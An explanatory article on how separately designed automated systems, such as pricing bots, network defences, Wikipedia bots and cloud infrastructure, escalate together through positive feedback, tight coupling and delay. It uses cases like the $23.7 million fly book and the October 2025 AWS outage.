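# How independently designed automated systems escalate together: positive feedback, tight coupling and correlated strategies

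## What does it mean for automated systems to escalate together?

Automated systems escalate together when their reactions to one another make their actions larger or more frequent. This can happen wherever separate organisations run software that acts without waiting for a person, and one program's actions become another's input. Examples include trading programs, pricing software, network defences and AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks in several steps). Even if each program does what its designers intended, the combined result may be one that none of the designers chose.

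### An invented case

In this invented example, a parcel carrier and an online shop exchange order data over the internet all day. Each company runs network defence software that automatically scores how hostile incoming traffic looks. When a partner's traffic looks hostile, the software blocks some of it and sends probes, which are test connections meant to find out what is at the other end. The higher the score, the more it blocks and probes.

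On the last day of the month, the shop counts its stock, and its servers send the carrier far more requests than usual. The carrier's defence scores the burst as suspicious, blocks a few of the shop's addresses and sends 20 probes. Attackers also probe a network before they break in, so the shop's defence scores the probes as hostile and sends back 30 of its own. The carrier's defence responds with 40, the shop's with 60, and the carrier's with 80. By the time an engineer checks, the stock count has been over for some time, but each defence has blocked the other company completely and no orders are getting through.

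This is positive feedback, in which each reaction pushes the change further in the direction it was already going. Negative feedback pushes against a change. If the carrier's defence had probed less whenever the shop's traffic grew more hostile, the burst would probably have faded. The loop gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop, divided by its size before. The carrier's 20 probes came back as 40, so the gain was 2. At that rate, 20 probes become more than 20,000 after ten trips. If each defence sent half as many probes as it received, the gain would be a quarter and the exchange would die out within a few trips.

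Coupling is how directly one system's action affects the other. It is loose if a defence only writes a report for an analyst to read the next morning, and tight if the defence acts automatically within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Strategies are correlated when they tend to err in the same direction at the same time. If the carrier and the shop bought their defences from the same vendor, for instance, both may misclassify the same harmless traffic.

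Engineers who need ten minutes to respond cannot control an exchange that takes a second per round, a mismatch known as speed asymmetry. Delay can also stop negative feedback from working. A defence that adjusts its probing using counts that are five minutes old keeps probing through the peak and cuts back only after the escalation has subsided. Two such defences can swing back and forth between heavy probing and little or none.

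### In what sense the escalation is emergent

The escalation is emergent in the sense that neither defence can escalate alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines emergent behaviours as those that a whole made of interacting parts exhibits but none of the parts exhibits individually. It distinguishes these from mere accumulation. If a thousand customers each send the carrier one request too many, the heavy load is not emergent because it is just the sum of their requests.

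*System-of-Systems Complexity* (2013), an engineering paper on networks of separately owned systems, says that emergent properties disappear when one splits the system into its parts, which amounts to a practical test for them. Its example is deadlock, in which two programs each wait for the other to release something and neither can proceed. The probing between the carrier and the shop passes the same test, because it stops when the connection between them is cut.

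Some definitions of emergence are stricter. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, treat behaviour as emergent only if nobody can deduce it from the individual components. That may exclude the invented case, since anyone who had both sets of rules could work out the 20, 30, 40 and 60 on paper. The computer scientist John Rushby, in his slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected. He answers that they are probably just unexpected, though in complicated settings it may help to treat them as a separate kind. Escalation has to come from the interaction, but it does not have to be surprising.

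Plenty of emergent behaviour is harmless, and much of the harmful kind does not escalate. Rushby describes the examples in Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* as mostly operating systems and networks that became slow or unfair. Darius and colleagues adopt Jochen Fromm's typology, which separates stable emergence, in which positive and negative feedback bring the whole to an equilibrium, from unstable emergence. Their example of the latter is a nuclear chain reaction, and the carrier and the shop are also unstable in this sense.

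### Faults, attacks and errors that spread

Suppose instead that the carrier's defence had a bug and probed every address it met a thousand times a second. The harm would continue with the shop disconnected, and repairing one program would end it. After an escalation, by contrast, engineers can inspect both programs and find that each meets its specification. In *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011) attribute the flash crash of 2010, a sudden fall and recovery of US share prices, to interactions between independently managed programs rather than to a software bug. These interactions created conditions that none of the owners had foreseen. A fault can still start an escalation, which is recognisable because the growth continues after the fault has stopped.

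A deliberate attacker who took over the shop's servers and scanned the carrier from there might leave much the same traces in the first minute. But the attacker has a goal and will pursue it whether or not the carrier responds, whereas the shop's defence stops soon after the carrier's does. An attacker who knew both companies' rules could also trigger emergent escalation by forging one burst of traffic and then doing nothing more.

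Errors that spread are the easiest to confuse with escalation because they also pass from system to system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how one AI agent hands a wrong output to another, which accepts it as valid. It cites a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent plans, another executes and a third criticises. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

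An error that is simply copied from one system to the next travels one way. If the shop sends a wrong delivery address and five of the carrier's databases copy it, the fifth copy is no more wrong than the first. The damage may well widen along the route, as Reid and colleagues note, and the spreading content may begin as an honest mistake or as something an attacker planted, so neither the damage nor the origin identifies an escalation. The identifying feature is a return path along which the disturbance comes back larger. Reid and colleagues also describe a borderline case, in which AI agents that deliberate over several rounds tend to move towards the apparent majority. Each agent that moves makes the majority look stronger, so the spread reinforces itself and becomes hard to distinguish from escalation.

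### What could turn the case into a runaway

Six conditions could each push the carrier and the shop over the edge, and nothing prevents several from acting at once.

- Reaction loops: each defence responds to the other's last move with a slightly larger one, so the exchange outlives the stock count that began it.
- Speed and tight coupling, the latter central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents: the defences exchange hundreds of moves before the engineer on duty has opened the first alert.
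- Common strategies: a hundred of the carrier's customers run the same defence with the same settings, and one round of probes sets off all of them.
- Shared signals: both companies subscribe to one published list of suspicious addresses, and a wrong entry makes many subscribers block and probe in the same minute.
- Signals that the systems produce themselves: the carrier's defence reports the shop to that list, then reads the list and raises the shop's score on the strength of its own report.
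- Mutual learning: every night each defence adjusts its thresholds to what the other did that day, and because both keep changing, neither has a fixed target to adjust to.

Common strategies and shared signals can make an initial shock very large, but they do not create a feedback loop by themselves. A hundred defences that block at the same moment deliver one large shock, which becomes an escalation only if something responds to it. Hammond and colleagues point out that trading programs with similar strategies may all sell at once because they act on the same signal, and that the problem could become much worse if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

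### Why testing each system alone misses it

Before installing their defence, the carrier's engineers test it on recorded attacks and recorded harmless traffic, and it handles both well. But a recording doesn't react to what the defence does, so the test can show only how strongly the carrier's defence responds. The loop gain depends just as much on how strongly the shop's defence responds to the carrier's, which the engineers can't measure without the shop's defence in the laboratory.

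*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a general result for AI agents: agents that are safe alone can be dangerous together. The proof uses numbered senders and receivers. A sender transmits its number and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if the number it receives matches its own, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, since a sender never runs the program and a receiver never gets a number. Sender 1 is also safe with receiver 2, but when it is paired with receiver 1, the numbers match and the receiver runs the dangerous program.

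A list of approved agents therefore cannot allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four belong on the list. But the list would then also allow sender 1 with receiver 1, which are unsafe together.

The proof establishes a logical point, but not how often the problem occurs. Its agents were constructed for the argument, and the harm comes from a single message, with no growth. The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious list. An inspector who refused every one of these receivers would reject many safe pairs but admit no dangerous ones. A similar rule for the carrier and the shop might forbid any defence from responding to a probe with a probe, which would stop their loop but also prevent some legitimate investigation.

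One alternative is to test the systems together. Franco and Gershenson show that, for agents with limited memory, a checker can decide whether a given starting point is safe by running the whole group. However, the run may need as many steps as there are combinations of the agents' states. If each agent has a thousand possible states, two agents may need a million steps and three a billion.

Developers do less joint testing than is feasible. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that single-agent evaluations cannot predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures. Some experimental evidence supports this. Darius and colleagues cite tests by Erisken and colleagues in which no linear combination of individual language models' results predicted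 how the models behaved as a group.

Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the agents as their owners will deploy them and letting them interact over many rounds, since these failures take time to develop. They concede that this is difficult because repeated runs from the same starting point can end differently, and the agents and the links between them may change after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that multi-agent failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

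Someone also has to be able to run the joint test. Sommerville and colleagues use the term "coalition of systems" for separately owned systems that work together, sometimes reluctantly, because it suits their owners. No one designs the coalition as a whole, each owner guards its own information, and any member may change its system without consulting the rest. The carrier will not give the shop its detection rules because a leak would help real attackers. Sommerville and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely predict how such a coalition will behave, because large coalitions contain so many changing relationships. That seems right for large coalitions, but it would be too pessimistic about two defences whose owners were willing to compare rules.

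### Why so much of the evidence comes from finance

Fast automated systems have competed in financial markets for decades. Sommerville and colleagues note that the systems' owners compete and may be openly hostile to one another. The fastest trading programs often hold a position for a second or less, and according to Hammond and colleagues, competition pushes firms towards programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them. So independent design, mutual reaction and speed asymmetry, which the invented case had to assume, are normal in financial markets.

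Markets also keep unusually good records. Exchanges timestamp orders and trades, which matters because any claim about a feedback loop is partly a claim about the sequence of events. Without timestamps, an investigator can see that two programs both became more active, but cannot tell whether one was responding to the other or both were responding to something else.

Hardly any comparable records of AI agent failures exist yet. Reid and colleagues attribute this to public databases capturing mainly harms that have already become public, and to companies seldom publishing the failures they discover internally because they worry about their reputations. There is also less to record so far, since few of the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 had deliberately connected several agents to one another.

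Not all of the evidence from finance applies outside markets. Trading programs affect one another through a price, which all of them can read and any of them can move by trading. The carrier and the shop share no such number, and their feedback loop runs through probes and blocked connections. Findings that depend on how prices form therefore have little bearing on them, but findings about gain, delay or identical rules may apply if somebody can measure these outside a market.

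## When does a reaction between two systems grow instead of dying out?

Shopping websites also leave a public record of prices, though a less detailed one than an exchange keeps. In April 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he kept reloading the page and worked out from the prices what the two sellers' software was doing.

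### The book that cost $23.7 million

Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The loop gain is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, so each daily round raised bordeebook's price by about 27%. At that rate, a price doubles in 2.9 days.

Eisen's figures closely match a constant gain of 1.2684 per round. On the first day, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times $1,730,045.91, or about $2,198,177. Two rounds raise it to about $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 on the second day. Ten rounds multiply the starting price by 10.78 and give roughly $23,698,690, which is within $35 of the peak of $23,698,655.93. Rounding in the two multipliers could explain the difference. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN,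 dates Eisen's observations to 8–18 April, which fits ten daily rounds.

Neither rule was faulty alone. Against a rival with a fixed price, each would have changed its seller's price once and stopped. Profnath's rule set a price just below its rival's, which suits a seller with a copy on the shelf. Bordeebook's rule of charging more looks odder, since buyers can see the cheaper copy. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller. It would then have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, and the markup would cover that purchase.

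Prices rose because of how the two sellers' rules combined. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the gain would have been 0.9983 × 0.9983, or 0.9966, and their prices would have halved about every 200 rounds. With bordeebook on the other side, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to bring the gain below 1, a threshold that a seller choosing a 0.17% discount has no reason to think about.

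On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed. Bordeebook followed with $134.97, the same markup as before, so its rule was still running. The price cut did not change the gain, so with both old rules in place, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak in about 51 days. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) found the price at $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers don't produce that exact figure from $106.23, so something in the arrangement had probably changed, but the price was rising again. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the rise.

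The gain also doesn't measure how long each round takes. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* pointed out that the price would have risen faster if the sellers had checked more than once a day. At one round a minute, the climb from $2.2 million to $23.7 million would have taken ten minutes.

### Richardson's equations

The booksellers' rules contained nothing that pulled a price back towards a sensible level. Most systems that react to one another have some such restraint, if only because acting costs money. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the restraint into a pair of equations for an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form:

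dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The first country adds arms in proportion to what the second one has (ky), slows down in proportion to the burden of its own arms (−ax), and has a constant grievance (g). The second equation has the same structure with its own coefficients.

Suppose the second country holds its arms at some level y. The first country's arms stop changing when ax = ky + g, so they settle at (ky + g)/a. One extra unit of y therefore eventually adds k/a units to x. By the same reasoning, one extra unit of x adds l/b units to y. The gain for the whole loop is the product, kl/ab. The race stays bounded if this gain is below 1, which means that the product of the two sides' restraints, ab, is greater than the product of their reactions, kl.

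That argument lets one country finish reacting before the other begins. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reach the same condition with both reacting at once. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from the equilibrium, the point at which both rates of change are zero. The constants g and h then drop out, and eliminating Y leaves a single equation:

d²X/dt² + (a + b) dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0

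Its solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]. With the minus sign, λ is always negative, so that part of the solution dies away. With the plus sign, λ is negative only if (a + b)² is greater than (a − b)² + 4kl, which simplifies to ab > kl. If ab is smaller than kl, λ is positive and any distance from the equilibrium grows exponentially.

For example, let a = b = 0.6, so that ab is 0.36, let g = h = 1, and let both countries start with no arms. If k = l = 0.5, kl is 0.25 and the gain is 0.25/0.36, or 0.69. If k = l = 0.7, kl is 0.49 and the gain is 1.36.

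| Year | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

In the first case λ is −0.1 and both countries level off at 10. In the second it is +0.1, and arms eventually double about every seven years. An observer would have trouble telling the two races apart during the first year or two.

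One calmer party can be enough to keep the race bounded, but a loop whose gain is slightly below 1 can still do a lot of damage before it levels off. If the first country keeps k = 0.7 and the second has l = 0.5, kl is 0.35, just under 0.36. The two countries now settle at 130 and 110, instead of 10, and take about 80 years to get halfway there.

A race also doesn't require hostility. If g and h are −1, both countries are content and would disarm if left alone. With k and l still at 0.7, the equilibrium is 10 for each country. They disarm if both start below that level and race if both start above it. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness, which in his model means a large k or l. The case without hostility is more relevant to automated systems, because their designers usually intend no harm to the other side, but a chance shock can still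 push both systems past the threshold.

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. Testing each pair separately would therefore miss the instability. If a third country joins the stable race with the same coefficients, a = 0.6 and k = 0.5, each country reacts to two others. Its combined reaction is then 1.0 against a restraint of 0.6, so the race escalates without limit.

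### What the equations leave out

Richardson's equations contain no budget, so they can predict 1,474 units of arms for a country whose economy supports 50. Economists who use them, according to Smith, have tended to add national income as an extra variable. The equations also leave out saturation, so a country reacts to its rival's thousandth warship as strongly as to its first. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) tries a version in which each side's chance of escalating follows an S-shaped curve and levels off when the rival is very aggressive. The two sides then settle at a finite level. In practice, then, a gain above 1 means growth up to some limit, which the carrier and the shop in the invented case reached when each had blocked the other completely.

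What each side reacts to matters as much as how strongly it reacts. The lecture notes also describe a country that reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, instead of the rival's total. That race is always bounded, however strong the reaction, because the gap closes as the country catches up. In Beckmann and colleagues' model, each side reacts to the change in the other's aggression, and the system is stable if neither side answers an increase with an equal or larger one.

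Richardson's equations also leave out strategy. Neither country looks ahead, bluffs or considers what its own build-up will provoke. Richardson knew this, and called the equations "a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think". The omission is a serious weakness in a model of governments, but the equations describe two pricing programs fairly well.

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had equal coefficients, so the yearly increase should plot as a straight line against the total. His four points lie close to a straight line. Its slope implies that k − a was about 0.73 per year, and its intercept implies that spending above roughly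 £195 million would keep growing. The excess over that level about doubled every year, from £4 million to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million.

Four points are very few, and other explanations would produce the same pattern, which Smith calls an identification problem. Two countries' arms spending can grow exponentially without either reacting to the other, because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that lobbies for orders, or because both are arming against a third.

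Most later tests have given Richardson's equations little support. Smith reports that surveys of the field find only limited evidence that stable equations of this type describe military spending over time. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) likewise begins by noting that researchers had tried many specifications and data sets and found little sign of a clear-cut arms race. Beckmann and colleagues fitted the equations to news-based data on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. One important prediction failed, and they concluded that the model is of limited use for describing escalation.

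These failures count against the equations as a theory of governments, but they don't affect the algebra. Nobody can observe a government's coefficients, and they may change with every election. When the reactions are lines of code, somebody can sometimes read the coefficients directly, as Eisen did to six digits, and the calculation can then be nearly exact. One pair of booksellers is weak evidence of how often real automated systems follow such simple rules.

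### Reactions that persist without growing

Wikipedia provides a much larger record of programs acting on one another's work. Its volunteers run bots, programs that do routine editing such as fixing links and correcting spelling. Sometimes one bot reverts another's edit, restoring the earlier version of the page. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) traced these reverts through 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human editor reverted other humans about 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese edition.

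Bots also returned reverts more often than people did. In 46% of the English bot pairs with any reverts, each bot had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9% of the human pairs. The typical gap between reverts was a month, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues described them as fights and took them as a sign that even simple, well-meant programs can end up in continuous disagreement.

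Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that a higher count of reverts does not mean that bots fight more than people. Bots edit far more than people, and as a share of edits, they revert each other less. In the paper's own data, reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of English bots' edits, while reverts of other humans made up about 8% of human edits.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study and disputed its conclusion. They collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another from seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. Of these, 561,936 were in encyclopedia articles. In 93.9% of the article reverts, the reverted bot did not revert the other bot on the same page. Another 4.5% were part of an exchange with one revert each way, and about 1.5% were part of a longer exchange.

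The two studies counted different things, which is why this seems to conflict with the earlier figure of 46%. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts between two bots across the whole encyclopedia. If one bot corrects another's link in the article on Estonia, and two years later the second corrects the first's link in the article on Niels Bohr, the pair counts as reciprocal. Geiger and Halfaker required both reverts to be on the same page, which is much closer to what people imagine when they hear of two bots fighting.

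They then read individual cases to find out what the bots had been doing. One involved a page titled "Japan-United States relations", with a hyphen, which only forwards readers to the main article. In 2009 an editor renamed the main article by adding spaces around the dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the page again. This restored the page's earlier wording, so DarknessBot appears in a database search as having reverted Xqbot. Both bots were running the same code to update the page after a human renamed the article, and neither would have edited the page again without another renaming.

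Forwarding pages of this kind and links between language editions made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. The largest burst came in March 2013, when Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English edition in 20 days. It was removing links that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's volunteers had discussed and approved this work in advance. If bot fights were ranked only by the number of reverts, this cleanup would count as the worst on record.

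Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts in articles were real conflicts, and at most 4%. They sorted most cases by the bots' edit summaries and checked samples by hand. Summaries can be wrong, so the exact share is uncertain, but even at 4% the great majority of reverts would be maintenance. The two studies also disagree less about the present than you would expect from their titles. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the conflict they saw had ended before they published, because most of it involved the language links that the central database replaced in 2013.

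One real fight took place in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted the text again, and on one page they made 41 reverts in four days. They reverted each other 396 times over 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug. This was a reaction loop, since each bot's edit set off the other's. But each edit only undid the one before, so the loop had a gain of 1 and the changes did not get any larger.

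Two systems can therefore react to each other repeatedly without escalating. A long series of moves and countermoves may come from two programs that are both responding to something else, as with the renamed article, or from a loop that repeats without growing. Evidence of escalation has to include the size or rate of the actions over successive rounds. Eisen had that information, but a count of reverts doesn't include it.

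A steady loop can still waste effort for a long time. From April 2010, Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form whenever it updated its lists of mathematical topics, and FrescoBot shortened them again every month or two. Neither developer objected to the other's aims. People noticed the rising price of the fly book within weeks, but nobody noticed this loop until October 2012, after the bots had made 41 reverts.

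## What do speed and tight coupling add?

Each round between Mathbot and FrescoBot took a month or more, so anyone who noticed them had plenty of time to step in. At a thousand rounds a second, nobody would have had time to intervene. This lack of time is half of the theory of accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which starts with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979.

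### Perrow and his critics

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically.

Perrow blamed the plant's interactive complexity and tight coupling more than he blamed its operators. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see, so failures are surprising. Tight coupling lets those failures spread before anyone understands them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mix-up over exam rooms can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways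 it might fail. Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they are built into the system, not that they are frequent.

He doubted that more safeguards would help, since each backup or alarm adds new interactions. He also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well, because complexity requires people on site who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires rehearsed responses under central control.

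A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied with examples of organisations that seemed to do both. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which were all complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. They found that when flying gets busy on a carrier, decisions pass from the formal hierarchy to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Constant training and overlapping checks by several people also contribute much to safety.

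The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents, some involving the safeguards themselves, and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Neither theory is easy to test, however. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow's two properties are too loosely defined to measure, and that few real accidents fit the theory.

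The Berkeley reply has a more specific weakness when applied to automated systems: its safeguards depend on people who can see a problem and discuss it. A carrier at its busiest lands an aircraft roughly once a minute, which leaves time for that. When two programs exchange moves every millisecond, people can still prepare beforehand and clear up afterwards, but they can't do what the sailor does. Coupling is partly a design choice, however, and an owner who wants more slack can often add some.

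### Corrections that arrive too late

Perrow described coupling in words. One simple equation shows how lost time can turn even a sensible correction into a source of trouble. Suppose that a program keeps an online service supplied with the right number of servers. Let x(t) be the surplus at step t, with a negative number for a shortage. At each step the program removes g servers for every surplus server it sees, but its figures are d steps old:

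x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−d)

This is negative feedback. Suppose g = 1, so the program removes exactly the surplus it measures. Suppose also that 100 surplus servers appear after a long period of balance.

| Step | No delay | Delay of one step | Delay of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
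| 6 | 0 | 100 | −200 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | −100 | 300 |
| 10 | 0 | −100 | 400 |

With current figures, the program removes the surplus of 100 in one step. With figures that are one step old, it does nothing at first because they still show the old balance. In the next step they show the surplus, and the program correctly removes 100. One step later they still show 100, so it removes another 100 and creates a shortage. The swings then repeat forever. With a delay of two steps, they grow.

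The remedy is to correct less at each step. With no delay, each step multiplies the surplus by 1 − g, so the surplus dies out for any g between 0 and 2. With a delay of one step, substituting x(t) = rᵗ gives r² − r + g = 0, whose two roots have a product of g. When g is above a quarter, the roots are complex numbers of equal magnitude, √g, so the swings change by a factor of √g per step and die out only if g is below 1. For a delay of d steps, the limit on g is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.62 for a delay of two steps.

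Speeding up a program can therefore make it unstable. A program that acts once a minute on figures a minute old has a delay of one step. If an engineer makes it act every ten seconds but leaves the figures a minute old, the delay becomes six steps and the limit on g falls from 1 to 0.24.

Two owners can also cross the limit together when neither would cross it alone. If each owner's program corrects 60% of the surplus measured one step earlier, either program is stable by itself. When both correct the same surplus, their combined g is 1.2 and the swings grow by about 10% per step.

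### Overload that outlasts its cause

Delay causes a different problem when programs react to not getting a reply. A program that sends a request to a server and gets no answer within a set time usually sends the request again. Retrying is the right response if the network lost the first message, but if the server is overloaded, the retry adds to the load, so more requests go unanswered and more programs retry. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave failures of this sort a common name and framework. A metastable failure is one that continues after its trigger has gone.

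*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates the simplest case, a server that can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones. Every unanswered request is resent after four steps. A short surge in demand causes a backlog that clears, but after a longer surge the backlog keeps growing even though demand has returned to 30.

The server has spare capacity for five requests per step, which sets the tipping point. If 20 requests are waiting and each is resent every four steps, they add five requests per step and use up that capacity. Beyond 20, the retries crowd out new requests, which then also time out, and the server ends up using much of its capacity to answer copies of requests it has already served. The booksellers' loop had the same gain at every price, but here the gain depends on the backlog. It is below 1 while the backlog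 is short and above 1 once the backlog is long enough.

These failures also happen outside simulations. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed to this cause at least 4 of the 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and the longest lasted over three days. Companies mainly publish reports on serious incidents, so the sample is of little use for estimating how often a retry loop starts and then fades. Some reports lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge whether a sustaining loop was present.

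Like retries, an empty cache (a store of recent answers) can keep such a failure going. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second behind a cache that deals with 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, which can't answer them in time, and without answers the cache can't refill.

Huang and colleagues also derive a safe load, at which this cannot happen. It equals the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which its own reactions can multiply the load or shrink the capacity. If programs may retry twice, each request can turn into three, so the safe load is a third of capacity. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. One database cluster that normally ran at 10–30% of its capacity recovered by itself from a severe overload. Most operators run much closer to capacity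 because idle machines cost money, and they accept the risk without knowing its size. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulation to predict when a service is vulnerable, which would let operators know the risk before accepting it.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues think that overload is a symptom of metastable failure rather than its cause. They studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, as in the delay example. In their account, the cause is a cycle of components. Each component would settle down if its neighbours were stable, but its attempts to recover disturb the next one. They prove that a metastable failure requires such a cycle, assuming that each component's own actions never move it further from its goal.

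A cycle alone is not enough to cause escalation, because the order in which the components act also matters. If the server in the simulation answers new requests before retries, it can clear the backlog without rejecting any requests. It also works if clients wait longer before each successive retry. Both methods delay the harmful reactions without changing the connection between the components.

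Researchers in distributed computing were late to describe the general pattern. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such failures well. The mechanism is more credible because several fields found it separately.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to copies of one program that undid each other's work. The copies, called DNS Enactors, maintained the records that tell other computers where to find DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend. Another program, the DNS Planner, regularly issued new plans for these records. Each Enactor picked up the latest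 plan, checked once that it was newer than the plan already in place, and then updated the records in turn. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate locations so that the loss of one would not stop the updates.

That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it worked through its plan, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and began deleting old plans. At the same moment, the slow Enactor wrote its old plan over the newer one at DynamoDB's main address. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

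This first failure combined old information with tight coupling, but it was not an escalation, because each Enactor acted once on the other's work and nothing grew. It also fits Perrow's doubts about safeguards, since AWS had added the extra Enactors for reliability and the failure required two of them.

Engineers had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the escalation came afterwards. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them. A lease is a time-limited claim that the system must renew before it can start new work on a server. There were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the system queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting machines to empty the queues. The system had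 all its leases back by 5:28 a.m. This was a metastable failure, because it was still going on almost two hours after the database had returned.

Another loop formed in the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. New servers were going into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed even though the servers were working. The system took servers out of use when a check failed and put them back when the next one succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, whose delays then triggered further removals. Engineers broke the loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removals. AWS's description fits positive feedback, but it gives no figures for successive rounds, so nobody outside the company can calculate the gain.

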